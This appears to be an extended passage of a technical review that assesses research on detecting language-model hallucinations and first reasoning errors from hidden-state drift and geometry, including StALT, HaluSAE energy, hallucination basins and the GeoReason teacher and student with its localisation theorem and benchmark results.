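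They do offer some evidence that length alone doesn't explain the result. Choosing the shortest of five answers was on average 1.4 points less accurate than majority voting. However, this compares traces for the same problem, while their AUROCs also reflect differences between easy problems with short traces and hard problems with long ones. Their early measurements are a better test. Within the first 4,000 tokens, when most traces should have had the same number of blocks, net and cumulative change could already reach an AUROC above 0.6. They also had a small classifier use these measures after 2,000 tokens to choose which of five traces to continue. This saved 61% of the tokens and was on average 2.1 points more accurate than majority voting.

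Trace length also helps to reconcile the results of Vilas and colleagues with those of Furuya and Tanimura. Total movement is the average movement multiplied by the number of movements, so if a correct trace moves 10% more per token but is half as long, its total is 45% lower. Both studies tested a Qwen3 model on the science questions. Correct traces had less total movement between blocks in the 14-billion-parameter version (AUROC 0.66 after reversing the sign) and more average movement between tokens in the 8-billion-parameter version (AUROC 0.63). These results are compatible, but nobody has computed both measures on the same traces.

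StALT is an average, so it doesn't automatically grow with length. Furuya and Tanimura also grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces by length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. This is good evidence that StALT measures something besides length, at least for that model and test set.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show that correcting for length can reverse a result. They measured directness, the distance between the start and end of a trace divided by the length of the path between them. Directness is 1 for a straight line and close to 0 for a long path that ends near its start. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and logic, and estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it.

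Before correction for trace length, traces for harder problems were less direct. Gjølbye and colleagues then subtracted the directness expected for a trace of each length. After this correction, traces for harder problems were more direct. The effect was strongest in programming, where the median rank correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for comparable models without reasoning training. In mathematics, the correlations were 0.05 and −0.11.

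Their study is about difficulty rather than correctness, but models fail more often on hard problems. After correcting for length, direct traces might therefore be more common among wrong answers across a whole test set, the opposite of what Vilas and colleagues found for aligned change. Among several attempts at the same problem, the correct ones could still be more direct. Testing this would require correcting for length and comparing traces within each problem.

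*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) controls for length differently, in tasks where a model works over several turns. Wrong episodes ran longer because of retries and stalls, so the study took one hidden state per turn and compared episodes at the same turn number. In all six comparisons, the hidden states of correct episodes spread out more over time than those of wrong ones. This supports the view that failing models can get stuck in a narrow region. Comparing at the same turn doesn't remove every effect of length, because the only correct episodes left at late turns are unusually long ones.

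### Local jumps, layers and subjects

A wrong output could also contain one large jump and still move less on average, because averaging over a long trace dilutes the jump. Yu and colleagues look at individual object names, where such a jump would be visible, while StALT averages over the whole trace. The two findings don't contradict each other, but no study here measures both a local jump and the total movement in the same hallucinated text.

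*Beyond Scalars* (2026) gives some direct support for separating progress from local disturbance. Correct reasoning had a larger overall displacement, while incorrect reasoning had higher curvature. The curvature peaked when a model went back from exploring an idea to reflecting on it. Wrong traces often alternated between the two, so they turned often without getting far. This agrees with Vilas and colleagues' result on net change, although turning is different from moving a long way in a single step.

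The size of the text unit may also matter. Movement between tokens includes the constant change from one word to the next, which mostly cancels out in the average of a 500-token block. A trace could therefore move a lot from token to token while its block averages hardly change. This is a plausible reason for the opposite signs, but it remains a conjecture until both kinds of movement are measured on the same traces.

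The evidence that layers matter is stronger. Vilas and colleagues measured movement across layers as a baseline, and on AIME its AUROC was 0.80 for the R1 model but 0.30 for Qwen3, so its relationship to correctness reversed between the two models. Changing how layers are weighted can also reverse this relationship for movement over time. For SmolLM3-3B on MATH-500, StALT had an AUROC of 0.72 with the standard weights, 0.44 when a higher temperature spread them over more layers, and 0.63 when all layers counted equally.

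It is less clear whether the relationship between movement and correctness has opposite signs in mathematics and factual recall. In the Qwen3 models, plain movement predicted correctness less well in non-STEM subjects than in STEM subjects, but correct answers still moved more. In SmolLM3 and gpt-oss, the signal disappeared in non-STEM subjects. These results suggest a weaker effect, not a reversal. The image captions do show a reversal, but they differ from the mathematics traces in model, distance measure, text length and definition of an error, so the subject may not be the cause.

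Movement does not always help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) compared correct and incorrect reasoning paths in COCONUT, a system whose intermediate reasoning steps are vectors rather than words. The paper found no substantial differences in the paths' spread, curvature, local continuity or directness.

### Checking the sign

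Anyone using drift to detect hallucinations should therefore check whether wrong answers drift more or less than right ones for the particular model, task, layer and formula. This check requires labelled examples, even for methods that need no training. StALT, applied unchanged to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on non-STEM questions, has an AUROC of 0.41, so treating low values as suspicious would flag correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

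A small sample can easily give the wrong direction. If the true AUROC is 0.6, the value measured from 20 correct and 20 wrong outputs has a standard error of about 0.09 and roughly a one-in-seven chance of falling below 0.5. With 100 of each, the chance is below 1%. These figures assume independent outputs. Five attempts at the same problem are not independent, so they provide less information than attempts at five different problems.

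The labelled examples must also be separate from those used to report performance. If a researcher chooses the sign after seeing the test results, an AUROC of 0.4 becomes 0.6, and no measure can score below 0.5. With 20 correct and 20 wrong outputs, an uninformative measure would then have an average AUROC of about 0.57.

Even a threshold with the right sign can become outdated when the model changes. Fine-tuning lowered StALT in Qwen3-4B while making the model slightly more accurate on the problems it was trained on. If low movement were treated as a warning, a threshold set before fine-tuning would flag more answers afterward, even though the model was making fewer mistakes on those problems.

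## Why would a sudden transition mean that the model has left known facts?

The usual explanation for drift detectors is that a model's hidden states stay in a familiar region while it recalls something it learned in training, and move elsewhere when it starts to invent. Suppose a model writes a short biography of a little-known chemist. It gets her birthplace and university right, then names a prize she never won. If this explanation is right, the hidden states should move most when the model names the prize.

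The step from "the state jumped" to "the model has left what it knows" needs four premises:

1. Recalling a fact keeps the hidden state in a stable region.
2. A claim with no support in what the model has learned pushes the state out of that region.
3. The push is abrupt enough to stand out between one step and the next.
4. Other causes of abrupt movement are rarer, or look different.

Since wrong answers move less than right ones in some models, at least one of these premises must fail some of the time.

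### A low-energy region for facts

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the account closest to this picture. It describes generation as a path over a landscape where true answers are at low elevations, and a hallucination as a sudden climb to a high plateau, where the path then stays.

To measure height, they first pass the hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large stock. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. For Gemma-2-9B, a model with 42 layers, the stock is 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time. The energy of a state is

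E = |s − μ|²

where s is the list of feature strengths for one token at one layer, and μ is the average of such lists over correct answers. Energy is therefore the squared distance from an average correct answer.

Chen and colleagues compared 900 correct and 900 hallucinated short answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. Up to layer 22, the two groups had nearly the same average energy. The gap then grew from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35, and levelled off. To build a detector, they calculated how much each feature in layers 23 to 35 favoured the wrong answer over the right one, then trained a simple probe on the 100 features with the largest effects. Some features matched recognisable mistakes. One was active when the model gave 1993 in place of the right year, and another when it confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on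 HaluEval and 0.80 on trivia questions from another dataset. The best rival method reached 0.84 and 0.79.

The energy jump accounts for only part of the detector's performance, and the finished detector does not measure energy or movement. With features picked at random, restricting the choice to layers 23 to 35 raised the AUROC on the trivia questions from 0.63 to 0.64. Picking features by their effect on the answer raised it to 0.78 with all layers included, and doing both gave 0.80. Restricting the layers helped more on HaluEval, where it added about 0.08.

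False answers also have higher energy partly because energy is defined as the squared distance from the average correct answer. Suppose that correct answers lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and false ones at 4 and 6. The average correct answer is at 1, so the correct answers have an energy of 1 each and the false ones have 9 and 25. If we measure from the average false answer instead, the false answers have an energy of 1 each and the correct ones have 25 and 9. The same reversal happens with any two groups that have equal spread and different averages. The energy gap is therefore evidence that the groups differ, but not that facts occupy an especially stable place.

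The growth across layers is also hard to interpret because vectors often get longer in deeper layers, as they do in GPT-2. If every vector became 4.5 times as long and nothing else changed, the gap would grow about 20-fold, which is roughly the growth Chen and colleagues found. They describe no correction for vector length.

### Recall can scatter the states

*Hallucination Basins* associates the stable region with hallucination rather than known facts. The region is a basin around an attractor, a state towards which nearby states move. The paper estimates an attractor for each layer by averaging the hidden states from about 1,000 prompts that carry almost no information, such as "Hello". In a hallucination, the hidden state moves back towards the attractor, and the question loses its influence on the answer. If each layer removes 20% of the remaining distance to the attractor, about 11%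 of the original distance is left after ten layers.

The states of correct answers should then be spread out, because each answer depends on its own question, while those of false answers should cluster. In small models, this held for questions with one right answer. With Llama-3.2-1B, the states of correct answers had 4.6 times the variance of hallucinated ones on HaluEval questions, and 10 times on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. The ratio was only 1.45 for summaries and 1.16 for TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The paper's explanation for TruthfulQA is that a model retrieves a learned misconception as confidently as a fact.

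The table gives AUROCs for a detector that compares a state's distance from the average correct state with its distance from the average hallucinated one.

| Model | HaluEval questions | MuSiQue | Summaries | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | – | – | 0.94 |
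| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | – | – | 0.94 |

In the two larger models the pattern reverses, and misconceptions become the easy case. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.98 to 0.57, even though those models had smaller samples. The perfect scores on MuSiQue are suspicious too. With Llama-3.2-1B, the best layer was layer 1, which is too early for a basin that forms by gradual contraction over many layers to explain perfect separation. A difference in the wording of the texts seems a more likely explanation.

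The theory also fits the measurements poorly. One theorem gives a lower bound on the variance ratio that rises with the number of acceptable answers, so summaries should have the highest ratios, but they had some of the lowest. As causal evidence, the paper reports that moving correct states towards the hallucinated average raises the probability of hallucination. However, that probability comes from a classifier trained to tell the two groups of states apart, so a rise is almost inevitable. The version of the test that altered states during generation used only five prompts.

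In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that recall scatters hidden states. They gave Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", blocked attention to the subject's name, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it drew on something the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it unassociated. For example, giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace is an associated error because training links the two strongly, while giving Portland for someone the model knows nothing about is an unassociated error.

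At Llama's layer 25, the average cosine similarity between hidden states within each group was about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but 0.5 for unassociated errors. Recall had spread the states out, while the states behind guesses stayed fairly close together. Cheang and colleagues attribute this closeness to the prompt template, which dominates the state when little information about the subject reaches it.

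This could complicate the use of drift to detect hallucinations, because a model's hidden states might move further between steps when it recalls facts about one subject after another than when it guesses throughout. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment compared separate prompts rather than successive sentences, but it agrees with the studies in which hidden states moved less for wrong outputs.

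The results support the idea that unsupported claims look different inside the model. For Llama, a probe on the last token's state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.69 for associated errors. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) follows the same question with either a correct or a hallucinated answer and finds that the model's final hidden state changes differently in the two cases. But such a difference need not mean that the state has left a stable region.

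### A pull towards a better-known name

Some errors seem to come from movement towards familiar facts. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist. The model strongly favours Elon Musk as the completion. Training texts link Musk far more often than Ganor to founding several technology companies, and this link outweighs the details that point to Ganor.

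At each layer, the method compares the hidden state from which the model will predict its answer with the output vector of every word in the vocabulary, and keeps the words that match best. It then replaces one token of the prompt at a time and measures how much the probability of each of these words falls. This gives a map for each layer of which words best match the state and which parts of the prompt support them.

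They also compute a contextual alignment score, which is the share of the state's alignment that is with words fitting the intended meaning. If those words have cosines with the state that add up to 0.6, and the competing words' cosines add up to 0.2, the score is 0.75. In one test, the prompt used "bank" to mean a river bank, but a small Qwen3 model answered in the financial sense. At layer 15, its map still centred on words such as "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27, it centred on "money" and "finance".

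Across the test prompts, the final-layer score had a correlation of −0.86 with the hallucination rate. A strong correlation is expected here, because the model chooses its next word by comparing that same state with the same output vectors, so a low score is nearly equivalent to a wrong answer. Calculating the score also requires knowing the intended meaning in advance, so it can't be used to detect hallucinations in new text.

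The Ganor case is only one example, and the main experiments used models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Still, the mechanism is plausible and would produce the kind of associated error that Cheang and colleagues found. If the mechanism is common, "leaving known facts" describes it poorly, because the model has learned far more about Musk than about Ganor.

### How abrupt is the change?

Chen and colleagues found a steep rise across layers, while Bhatia and colleagues often saw a gradual shift. Both studied changes from layer to layer, whereas drift detectors compare one step with the next. A difference at layer 30 could appear as drift when a text passes from a true sentence to a false one, but the HaluEval answers averaged about five tokens, and nobody followed a longer text through such a change. Drift detection requires a separation between correct and wrong steps, and Alvarez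 and Baheri formally assume a version of it in their method, called the transport margin.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, followed the model's behaviour across the generated text. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found 27 prompts with at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. All completions of a prompt start from the same text, so the model's state is identical before the first new token. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the correct and hallucinated runs had clearly different next-token probabilities immediately after the first new token. None showed a gradual separation.

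This is weaker evidence of an abrupt break than it seems, because the study's design makes one likely. For the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", correct runs began with Naypyidaw and wrong ones with Yangon, the former capital. Akarlar acknowledges that the first differing token changes the input for everything after it. Two correct answers with different openings would also diverge, but the study doesn't compare such answers, so it's unclear how much of the jump is due to error.

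Other prompts showed no branching. All 20 completions about the invented Treaty of Borgovia were fabrications. A probe given only the prompt's last hidden state predicted how often each prompt would lead to hallucination, with a correlation of 0.78. This correlation disappeared when prompts about invented things and prompts with false premises were each examined separately, so the probe was mostly detecting the type of prompt. Even so, an answer that is fabricated from its first word has no factual part for the hidden state to leave.

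### Adding misleading context

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Shadows in the Attention* to have causal evidence that drift raises the risk of hallucination. They asked six open Llama, Falcon and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, questions from TruthfulQA. They repeated each question over 16 rounds, starting with no added context and adding one snippet per round. One series used relevant snippets that were mostly accurate but contained subtle errors, and the other used irrelevant or distracting ones.

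Their main drift measure is the cosine distance between the model's final hidden states with and without the added context, so it compares different prompts, not successive steps of an answer. They also measured how attention changed, using its entropy (how widely it spreads over the tokens), the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original pattern, and the correlation between the old and new rankings of tokens.

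After one irrelevant snippet, 88% to 96% of answers counted as hallucinated, depending on the model, and from the fifth round onward all did. With relevant snippets, the rate started as low as 78% and ended at around 90%. Wei and colleagues conclude that all four internal measures rose at first and stabilised after five to seven rounds.

Their figures are less uniform than that:

- **Cosine drift** rose from 0.19 to 0.24 by round 3 in Llama3-8B with relevant context, then fell to 0.21. In Falcon3-7B it fell from 0.34 to 0.31. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with irrelevant context, it fell from 0.14 in round 1 to 0.06 in round 9, while the hallucination rate rose from 90% to 100%.
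- **Attention entropy** kept rising. In Qwen2.5-7B with relevant context, the increase over the starting value was 0.87 in round 1, 1.57 in round 5 and 2.03 in round 15.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** did level off, at about 0.69, but it was already at least 0.67 in round 1.
- **Rank correlation** moved from about −0.09 towards 0.

Prompt length may explain much of the change in attention. If attention is spread evenly, doubling the number of tokens raises its entropy by 0.69. The divergence had to level off because after the first round it was already close to its maximum, which is 0.693 with natural logarithms. Wei and colleagues instead interpret the levelling off as "attention-locking", a point after which hallucinations resist correction.

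The hallucination rates are doubtful as well. An answer counted as hallucinated if any of three automatic checks flagged it, and one check flagged names or numbers that did not appear in the reference answers. A separate score for similarity to the reference answers was 0.8228 in round 7 with relevant context for a Llama model, a Qwen model and both Falcon models. Different answers are unlikely to get the same score to four decimal places. The scoring may have included the added context, which was the same for all the models.

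Even with perfect measurements, this experiment couldn't show that drift causes errors. Wei and colleagues changed the context and observed both the hidden state and the answer. A misleading snippet can change the answer by suggesting something false, and it changes the hidden state simply by being new text, so the two changes can occur together without one causing the other. A series with only accurate, helpful snippets could have helped separate them. If it moved the hidden state just as far but reduced errors, drift itself could not be the problem. A more direct test would alter the hidden state while keeping the prompt fixed. The experiment included neither test, so it supports only the conclusion that misleading context can affect both the hidden state and the answer.

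### Jumps without errors, and errors without jumps

A change of topic can make the hidden state jump even when every sentence is true, for example when the chemist's biography turns from her research on polymers to her childhood on a farm. None of these experiments compares such a change with an invented claim that introduces equally new material, so it is unknown which would move the state more.

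Corrections are an even clearer problem for a drift score. Suppose a mistake moves the step vector from a to b, and a correction moves it back to a. Both movements have length |b − a|, so the score flags them equally strongly. A real correction wouldn't return the vector exactly to a, because the mistake remains in the text, but the movement could still be large. Distance from the average correct state, as in Chen and colleagues' energy, could in principle distinguish the two, since it should rise with the mistake and fall with the correction. But unlike a plain drift score, it needs labelled correct answers.

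Sometimes a correct continuation must break with the text before it. One of Akarlar's prompts began "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". Ten of the 20 completions were correct, including one that pointed out that the river does not flow through Europe. The other ten were wrong, and the quoted one accepts the premise and discusses the river's effect on the climate. Akarlar did not measure drift between neighbouring steps, but a detector that treats every break as a warning could flag the correct completion that rejects the premise and miss the wrong one that accepts it.

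Harmless jumps matter because correct steps usually outnumber first errors. Suppose 5% of steps are first errors, and 60% of first errors produce a jump, compared with 10% of correct steps. In 1,000 steps, 30 jumps would come from first errors and 95 from correct steps, so only 24% of jumps would mark an error. The detector could still be useful for deciding which steps to check.

A false belief learned in training creates the opposite problem, because the error may produce no unusual movement. When a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, it uses much the same recall process as for a true fact. Cheang and colleagues found that such associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. Associated errors were therefore about 29% of all wrong answers about the most popular subjects.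 The exact share depends on how one separates the two kinds of error, but associated errors are clearly not rare. Contrastive training based on answer agreement has a similar problem, since a model can repeat a falsehood consistently.

### From distance to knowledge

A drift score measures the distance between two hidden states. The distance alone can't show whether the model has left known facts, because that depends on what the states represent. A movement of the same length could lead from a recalled fact to an invention, from an invention back to a fact, or from one fact to another.

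Testing this interpretation requires a measure of the model's knowledge that does not use drift. One candidate is the attention-blocking test used by Cheang and colleagues, which estimates how strongly an answer depends on learned associations with its subject. Researchers could apply it to each claim in a long text, then compare drift at unsupported claims with drift at recalled ones, matching the claims for sentence length, wording and change of topic. If the hidden state still moved further at unsupported claims, researchers would have good reason to interpret a jump as a departure from learned knowledge. Drift would still not be a test of truth, because a false claim such as "Obama was born in Chicago" can draw on learned knowledge as strongly as a correct answer does.

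## Can the first wrong step be located?

To locate an error, a detector has to pick out one step, which is harder than giving wrong steps higher scores on average. Alvarez and Baheri try to do this with GeoReason, which treats the first error as a sudden departure from the paths that correct reasoning normally takes. Most of the evidence on this question comes from ProcessBench and PRM800K, two datasets of mathematical solutions with labelled steps.

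### The labelled solutions

ProcessBench, built by Zheng and colleagues, contains 3,400 solutions from twelve open models. For each solution, a detector must give the number of the first wrong step or report that there is none. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution unless three experts gave the same answer, which removed about 30% of those labelled. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many debatable errors.

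The solutions average between five and nine steps, depending on problem difficulty, and many errors come in the first few. Of the solutions, 1,179 (34.7%) contain no error, so a detector that never raises an alarm is right 34.7% of the time. To avoid rewarding such a detector, Zheng and colleagues use an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones. A detector that never raises an alarm has an F1 of 0, and one that gets 40% of the flawed solutions and 80% of the sound ones right has an F1 of 53%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still scores the benchmark this way.

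PRM800K, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), is much larger, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. One model based on GPT-4 generated all the solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. When choosing solutions to label, the researchers favoured those that had a wrong final answer but scored highly on their best automatic checker.

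They also trained their checkers on labels only up to the first incorrect step. Zheng and colleagues point out that the solutions in one part of the PRM800K test set all end at their first incorrect step. A detector that can identify the last step of such a solution could therefore find the error without checking any mathematics.

The position of the first error depends on the labelling rule, even when labellers are careful. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on labels derived from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of flags the verifier raised before the error marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The paper attributes most of its gap on ProcessBench to the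 difference in rules but does not test this directly. Lean can also reject sound mathematics. One step used a true fact about divisibility, but its Lean version named a library lemma in a form that Lean did not accept, so the labelling procedure recorded a misapplied theorem.

### The teacher

GeoReason consists of two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher begins with one vector hₜ for each step, the average of the step's hidden states at the last layer. It then centres and rescales these vectors using the correct steps of the same trace:

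h̃ₜ = (hₜ − m) / (s + ε)

Here m is the mean of the correct steps, s is their typical spread per coordinate, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Next, the teacher looks for directions that separate errors from correct steps. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Contrastive PCA compares two sets, and GeoReason's version uses the matrix

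M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

where μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of the correct steps, and μ₁ and C₁ are those of the first errors. Later wrong steps also count towards μ₁ and C₁, but with only a quarter of the weight. The first term favours directions in which the average error lies far from the average correct step. The second favours directions in which errors vary widely, and the third penalises directions in which correct steps vary widely too. The standard value of α is 1.

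Suppose one direction reflects the topic, and correct steps and errors have the same mean and a variance of 9 along it. Along another direction, the means differ by 2, and the variance is 2 for errors and 1 for correct steps. The topic direction scores 0 + 9 − 9 = 0, and the other scores 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. Without subtracting the variance of correct steps, the scores would be 9 and 6, and the topic direction would rank higher.

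The teacher keeps the 16 directions with the highest scores and writes zₜ for a step's position in them. A small neural network then turns seven features into a probability that the step is wrong:

- the position zₜ
- its length
- its length relative to the lengths for the trace's correct steps
- the displacement length
- the second difference
- the average of the last two quantities' squares over three steps
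- the direction cosine

Alvarez and Baheri prove that, with α = 1, contrastive PCA maximises the average squared distance from errors to correct steps minus the average squared distance between correct steps. A large difference does not guarantee good detection. If the means of errors and correct steps are 3 apart along a direction and both variances are 1, the difference is 9. If the means are equal and the variances are 26 for errors and 16 for correct steps, it is 10. With normally distributed values, the first direction would give an AUROC of about 0.98 and the second, judged by distance from the mean, only about 0.58.

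Computing m and s requires knowing which steps are correct, so no detector could compute the teacher's scores this way on a new trace. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge this and present the scores as a diagnostic of whether the hidden states contain a signal.

### The student

The student uses no labels at test time. It is a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards while keeping a running memory, followed by a small classifier. It takes the unnormalised step vectors and gives each step a probability of being wrong. The first step whose probability reaches the threshold is its estimate of the first error.

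In training, the student learns from both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, a procedure called distillation. A temperature makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme; a temperature of 2, for example, changes 0.98 to 0.875. An extra output also learns to reproduce the teacher's features, and Alvarez and Baheri remove it after training.

The student processes the trace both forwards and backwards, so its score for step 3 also depends on step 4 onwards. It therefore works only after the trace is complete and can't stop a model in the middle of a mistake. Later text may also make the first wrong step easier to locate, for instance if the model backtracks after an error.

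Alvarez and Baheri criticise process reward models, separate models trained to grade steps, for needing costly human labels. Their student model also needs step labels for training. Its practical advantage is that it does not run a second language model on the finished text.

### The localisation theorem

The theorem behind GeoReason concerns an idealised score, S(t). This is the average squared distance from step t's position, displacement and second difference to those of correct steps, with some weighting of the coordinates. Let μ be a reference level for correct steps, γ the margin by which the first error should exceed it, and τ the number of the first wrong step. The threshold is μ + γ/2. Three things can go wrong:

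- With probability at most a, the estimated score differs from S(t) by more than γ/4 at some step up to τ.
- With probability at most b, the first error's true score falls below μ + γ.
- For each earlier step, with probability at most q, the true score reaches μ + γ/4.

If none of these happens, the first error's estimated score is at least μ + 3γ/4, which is above the threshold, and every earlier estimate stays below it. Adding up the probabilities of failure gives

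P(the detector names step τ) ≥ 1 − a − b − (τ − 1)q

with q = exp[−c · min(γ²/16ν², γ/4B)]. The constants c, ν and B describe how quickly high scores become rare among correct steps, so q falls fast as the margin grows.

If a = 0.02, b = 0.05 and q = e⁻⁵ (about 0.0067), the bound for an error at step 10 is 1 − 0.07 − 9 × 0.0067, or about 0.87. It falls to about 0.26 at step 100, and from step 140 it is below zero and guarantees nothing. The bound is pessimistic because it adds up the false-alarm probabilities as if no two false alarms could happen together. If false alarms were independent, the bound at step 100 would be about 0.44, which is still a steep fall that matters for long outputs.

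The theorem's main assumption is that the first error is visible in the hidden states. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that if an error produces the same kind of trajectory as correct reasoning, no method based only on geometry is guaranteed to find it. The theorem therefore describes what follows if errors stand out, but provides no evidence that they do. The paper also gives no measurements of γ, b or q for a real model.

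*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) provides a guarantee without assuming that errors are visible. It calibrates any fixed step score, even an inaccurate one, on labelled traces to control the risk of certifying an opening stretch of text that contains an error. Steps within a trace may depend on each other in any way, but the new trace and the calibration traces must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. A poor score would presumably certify little of the text.

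Alvarez and Baheri also show that the student and teacher make the same decisions if the student's score is always closer to the teacher's than the teacher's score is to the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the teacher's scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the student can be off by almost 0.3 at every step without changing any decision. If one of the teacher's scores is 0.48, an error of just over 0.02 can change the decision at that step.

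### Results on familiar data

Alvarez and Baheri tested both models on ProcessBench, PRM800K, HaluEval and TruthfulQA. Their baselines included a linear probe, which reads each step vector separately, and token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next token.

| | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC for wrong steps** | | | | |
| Teacher | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
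| Student | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 0.545 | 0.508 | 0.644 |
| **First-error accuracy** | | | | |
| Teacher | 68.7% | 88.4% | 68.7% | 93.2% |
| Student | 34.4% | 92.9% | 78.6% | 96.8% |
| Linear probe | 24.4% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 89.3% |
| Token entropy | 46.3% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 68.5% |

The student ranks steps better than the baselines on all four datasets. But on ProcessBench, the hardest test of location here, it finds the first error in only 34.4% of cases. Three baselines do better, with token entropy at 46.3%, an attention-based method at 43.8% and a perplexity-based method at 43.2%. If this accuracy includes solutions without errors, a detector that never raises an alarm would do about as well as the student.

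The abstract's claim that both models outperform the baselines on familiar data is therefore wrong for locating the first error on ProcessBench. The text also reports that the teacher has the highest AUROC on TruthfulQA and the highest first-error accuracy on PRM800K and HaluEval, but the student scores higher in all three cases. The paper describes the teacher as an upper bound, yet the student scores higher in five of eight comparisons.

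A detector can have a good AUROC and still misidentify the first wrong step, because a single false alarm on an earlier step decides the answer. Counting every step after the first error as wrong can also inflate the AUROC, since wrong steps then tend to come late. Suppose four traces have six steps each. Three have their first errors at steps 2, 4 and 6, and the fourth has none. Using only the step number as the score gives an AUROC of 0.78. The BiLSTM reads the steps in order, so it could learn a similar pattern. A baseline using only the step number would show how much this matters.

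The near-perfect result on PRM800K has another possible explanation. If Alvarez and Baheri used solutions that stop at the first error, the student could learn that the last step is usually wrong. It is unclear from their description of the data whether they did. The ending can't be the only clue, though, because the linear probe also does well there, with an AUROC of 0.913, and it has no information about where a solution ends.

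HaluEval and TruthfulQA provide weaker evidence about location because their answers are often short. When an answer has only one sentence, finding the first error just means deciding whether the answer is wrong.

A language model can also look for the first wrong step by reading the solution's text. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini reached an average F1 of 87.9% on ProcessBench when asked to critique each step, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on PRM800K reached 56.5%. These F1 scores aren't directly comparable with GeoReason's results, which are plain accuracies. Alvarez and Baheri did not test either kind of model as a baseline.

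### Does the teacher detect errors or its own labels?

The most direct evidence for a sudden excursion is a plot of steps in the contrastive space. In this plot, 83.9% of first errors lie more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later steps. Later steps thus seem to move partly back towards the correct region.

To interpret these percentages, we also need to know what percentage of correct steps lie outside the same boundary. If the points were normally distributed, 32% would lie outside it along a line and 61% in a plane. 83.9% is above both, but 41.1% is between them and could be unremarkable.

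The teacher's centring also creates some separation between correct and wrong steps by itself. The mean m is taken over correct steps only, so each one pulls m towards itself. Correct steps therefore tend to lie closer to m than wrong steps do, even if the two kinds of step do not otherwise differ.

To see the size of this effect, suppose that all step vectors come independently from the same normal distribution, so they contain no information about errors. With n correct steps in a trace, the expected squared distance from m is proportional to 1 − 1/n for a correct step and 1 + 1/n for a wrong one. If n is 3, the wrong step's expected squared distance is twice that of a correct step. If the vectors vary equally in 16 directions, distance from m would have an AUROC of 0.91 with three correct steps, 0.79 with five and 0.65 with ten.

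Traces with only one correct step are more extreme. The mean is that step itself, so its normalised vector and the spread s are both zero, and the teacher divides the wrong step's displacement by the tiny number ε. If the first step is wrong, there is no correct step to average. Early errors are common in ProcessBench, so these cases can't be rare.

Real step vectors are neither independent nor normally distributed, so the calculation doesn't show how much of the teacher's score comes from this effect. A simple control would be to take traces without errors, label a random step in each as the first error, and run the teacher again. Any success at finding these fake errors would have to come from the procedure.

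The effect is mainly on the position features. Displacements do not depend on m, so the drift features are largely unaffected. But Alvarez and Baheri do not report testing the teacher with only the position features or only the drift features, so it is unclear whether drift contributes anything to these results.

### Results on new models and datasets

The cross-model experiments used one Qwen, one Llama and one Mistral model. When Alvarez and Baheri trained the student on hidden states from one of these models and tested it on the same one, its AUROC was between 0.935 and 0.939. When they tested it on the other two, AUROC fell to between 0.334 and 0.585, and first-error accuracy fell from about 75% to between 27.0% and 35.4%.

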